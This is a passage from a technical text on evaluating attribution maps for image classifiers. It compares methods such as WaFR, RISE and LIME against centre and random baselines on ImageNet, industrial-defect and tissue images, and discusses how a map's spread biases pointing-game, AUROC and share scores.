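The centre map is the same for every photograph, yet its highest point fell on the object in 69% of 247 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, because photographers tend to put objects in the middle. For a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ hit the object 38% of the time, HSIC 63% and WaFR 82%. HSIC therefore did worse than the centre map, which would be easy to miss without this control. The grid pointing game has the advantage that the centre map scores only 0.25, the same as a random map, because the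 four cells meet in the middle.

The table shows some of the results on larger images. The factory images, from the VisA collection, have outlined defects, and the tissue images have outlined tumours. Danese and colleagues computed the AUROC only in the target's surroundings. "Share" is the fraction of the positive score that lies in a box around the target.

| Map | AUROC, factory images | Share, factory images | AUROC, tissue images | Share, tissue images |
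|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.500 | 0.019 | 0.500 | 0.047 |
| Centre | 0.688 | 0.034 | 0.681 | 0.083 |
| LIME | 0.656 | 0.056 | 0.599 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.691 | 0.116 | 0.662 | 0.148 |
| RISE | 0.923 | 0.021 | 0.620 | 0.049 |
| WaFR | 0.919 | 0.648 | 0.684 | 0.220 |

By AUROC, the centre map does better than LIME on both collections and almost as well as WaFR on the tissue images, where WaFR is clearly ahead only in the share. The random map's share is close to the average fraction of the image that the box covers, so it would rise if the targets were larger. So neither 0.5 nor 0 is a sensible baseline for these scores, and a result means little until we know what a map without any information would score.

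RISE shows how strongly a map's spread can affect such a score. On the factory images, it has the highest AUROC in the table, but its share is hardly better than random. It averages masks with no negative values, so it gives almost every pixel a positive score, and in a large image these faint background scores add up to more than the peak on the defect. When Danese and colleagues kept only the top 0.1% of pixels in each map, without changing their order, RISE's share rose from 0.021 to 0.585, while WaFR's rose only from 0.648 to 0.658.

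WaFR also benefits from giving positive scores only to the small regions that its search singled out. When Danese and colleagues kept the original values for the other regions, its share on the factory images fell to 0.620, still the highest among the methods that work by altering the image.

Other scores favour wide maps. The usual pointing game checks whether a map's highest pixel is on the object, and a common implementation counts a tie as a hit if any of the tied pixels is on the object. Danese and colleagues point out that a uniform map would then score 1.000, so they pick one of the tied pixels at random. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie in maps made of large uniform blocks. Picking a single pixel removed most of the advantage that LIME and KernelSHAP had when any tied pixel could count as a hit.

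### Varying the known extent

None of these scores tests whether a map has the right spread. The pointing game uses only one pixel, the mass score is unaffected by missing pixels, and the rank score is given the correct number of pixels. Completeness and compactness come closer to testing spread, but results for a single target size can still be misleading. A method whose maps always cover 8% of the image would look excellent on targets that cover 8%.

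A test of spread should therefore vary the number of pixels the model uses and check whether the measured spread changes with it. If these pixels contribute equally, a correct map's DI or effective number of pixels should form a straight line when plotted against the known number. With a coarse-grid method, the measured values would instead stop falling at the smallest area the method can show.

The table shows a worse effect that faint noise can have. It extends the earlier example of a noisy 10,000-pixel map, where contributing pixels score 1 and all others 0.05, to larger numbers of contributing pixels.

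| Contributing pixels | Correct DI | Measured DI | Effective number of pixels | Pixels above half the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 84 | 7,190 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 41 | 3,670 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 55 | 6,060 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The measured DI falls by half when the true number of contributing pixels rises from 100 to 1,000, because noise then makes up a smaller share of the total. Comparing two networks by DI could therefore rank them in the wrong order, even though the method ranks every pixel correctly for both. Counting the pixels above half the maximum gives the exact number here, but only because the noise is weak and all the contributions are equal.

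The test also needs to check location, since shuffling a map's pixels does not change its spread. It should vary the image size while keeping the target the same, to check that the count of attributed pixels stays constant and the DI shrinks in proportion as the image grows.

The hardest part is knowing which pixels the model uses. Danese and colleagues trained networks to detect a checkerboard between 16 and 256 pixels wide in images up to 8,192 pixels wide. The checkerboard's size is known, but the network may use only a fraction of its pixels, because the pattern repeats and a small piece might be enough to recognise a large one. Setting the weights by hand avoids this problem. Cutting connections, as in DiFull, at least puts an upper limit on the pixels the network can use, and researchers can vary that limit.

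Another experiment by Danese and colleagues comes close to testing whether an attribution map's spread matches how much of the image matters. They placed between 1 and 16 targets in an image and combined the targets' scores by a fixed rule, so they knew how many targets mattered. When the output was the average of the scores, every target contributed, and WaFR found at least 95% of them at each image size. When the output was the lowest score, WaFR found 98.8% of the targets in images with 16 targets. These percentages reflect missed targets but not surplus pixels, so a full test would also have to measure how much of each map lay outside the targets as their number grew.
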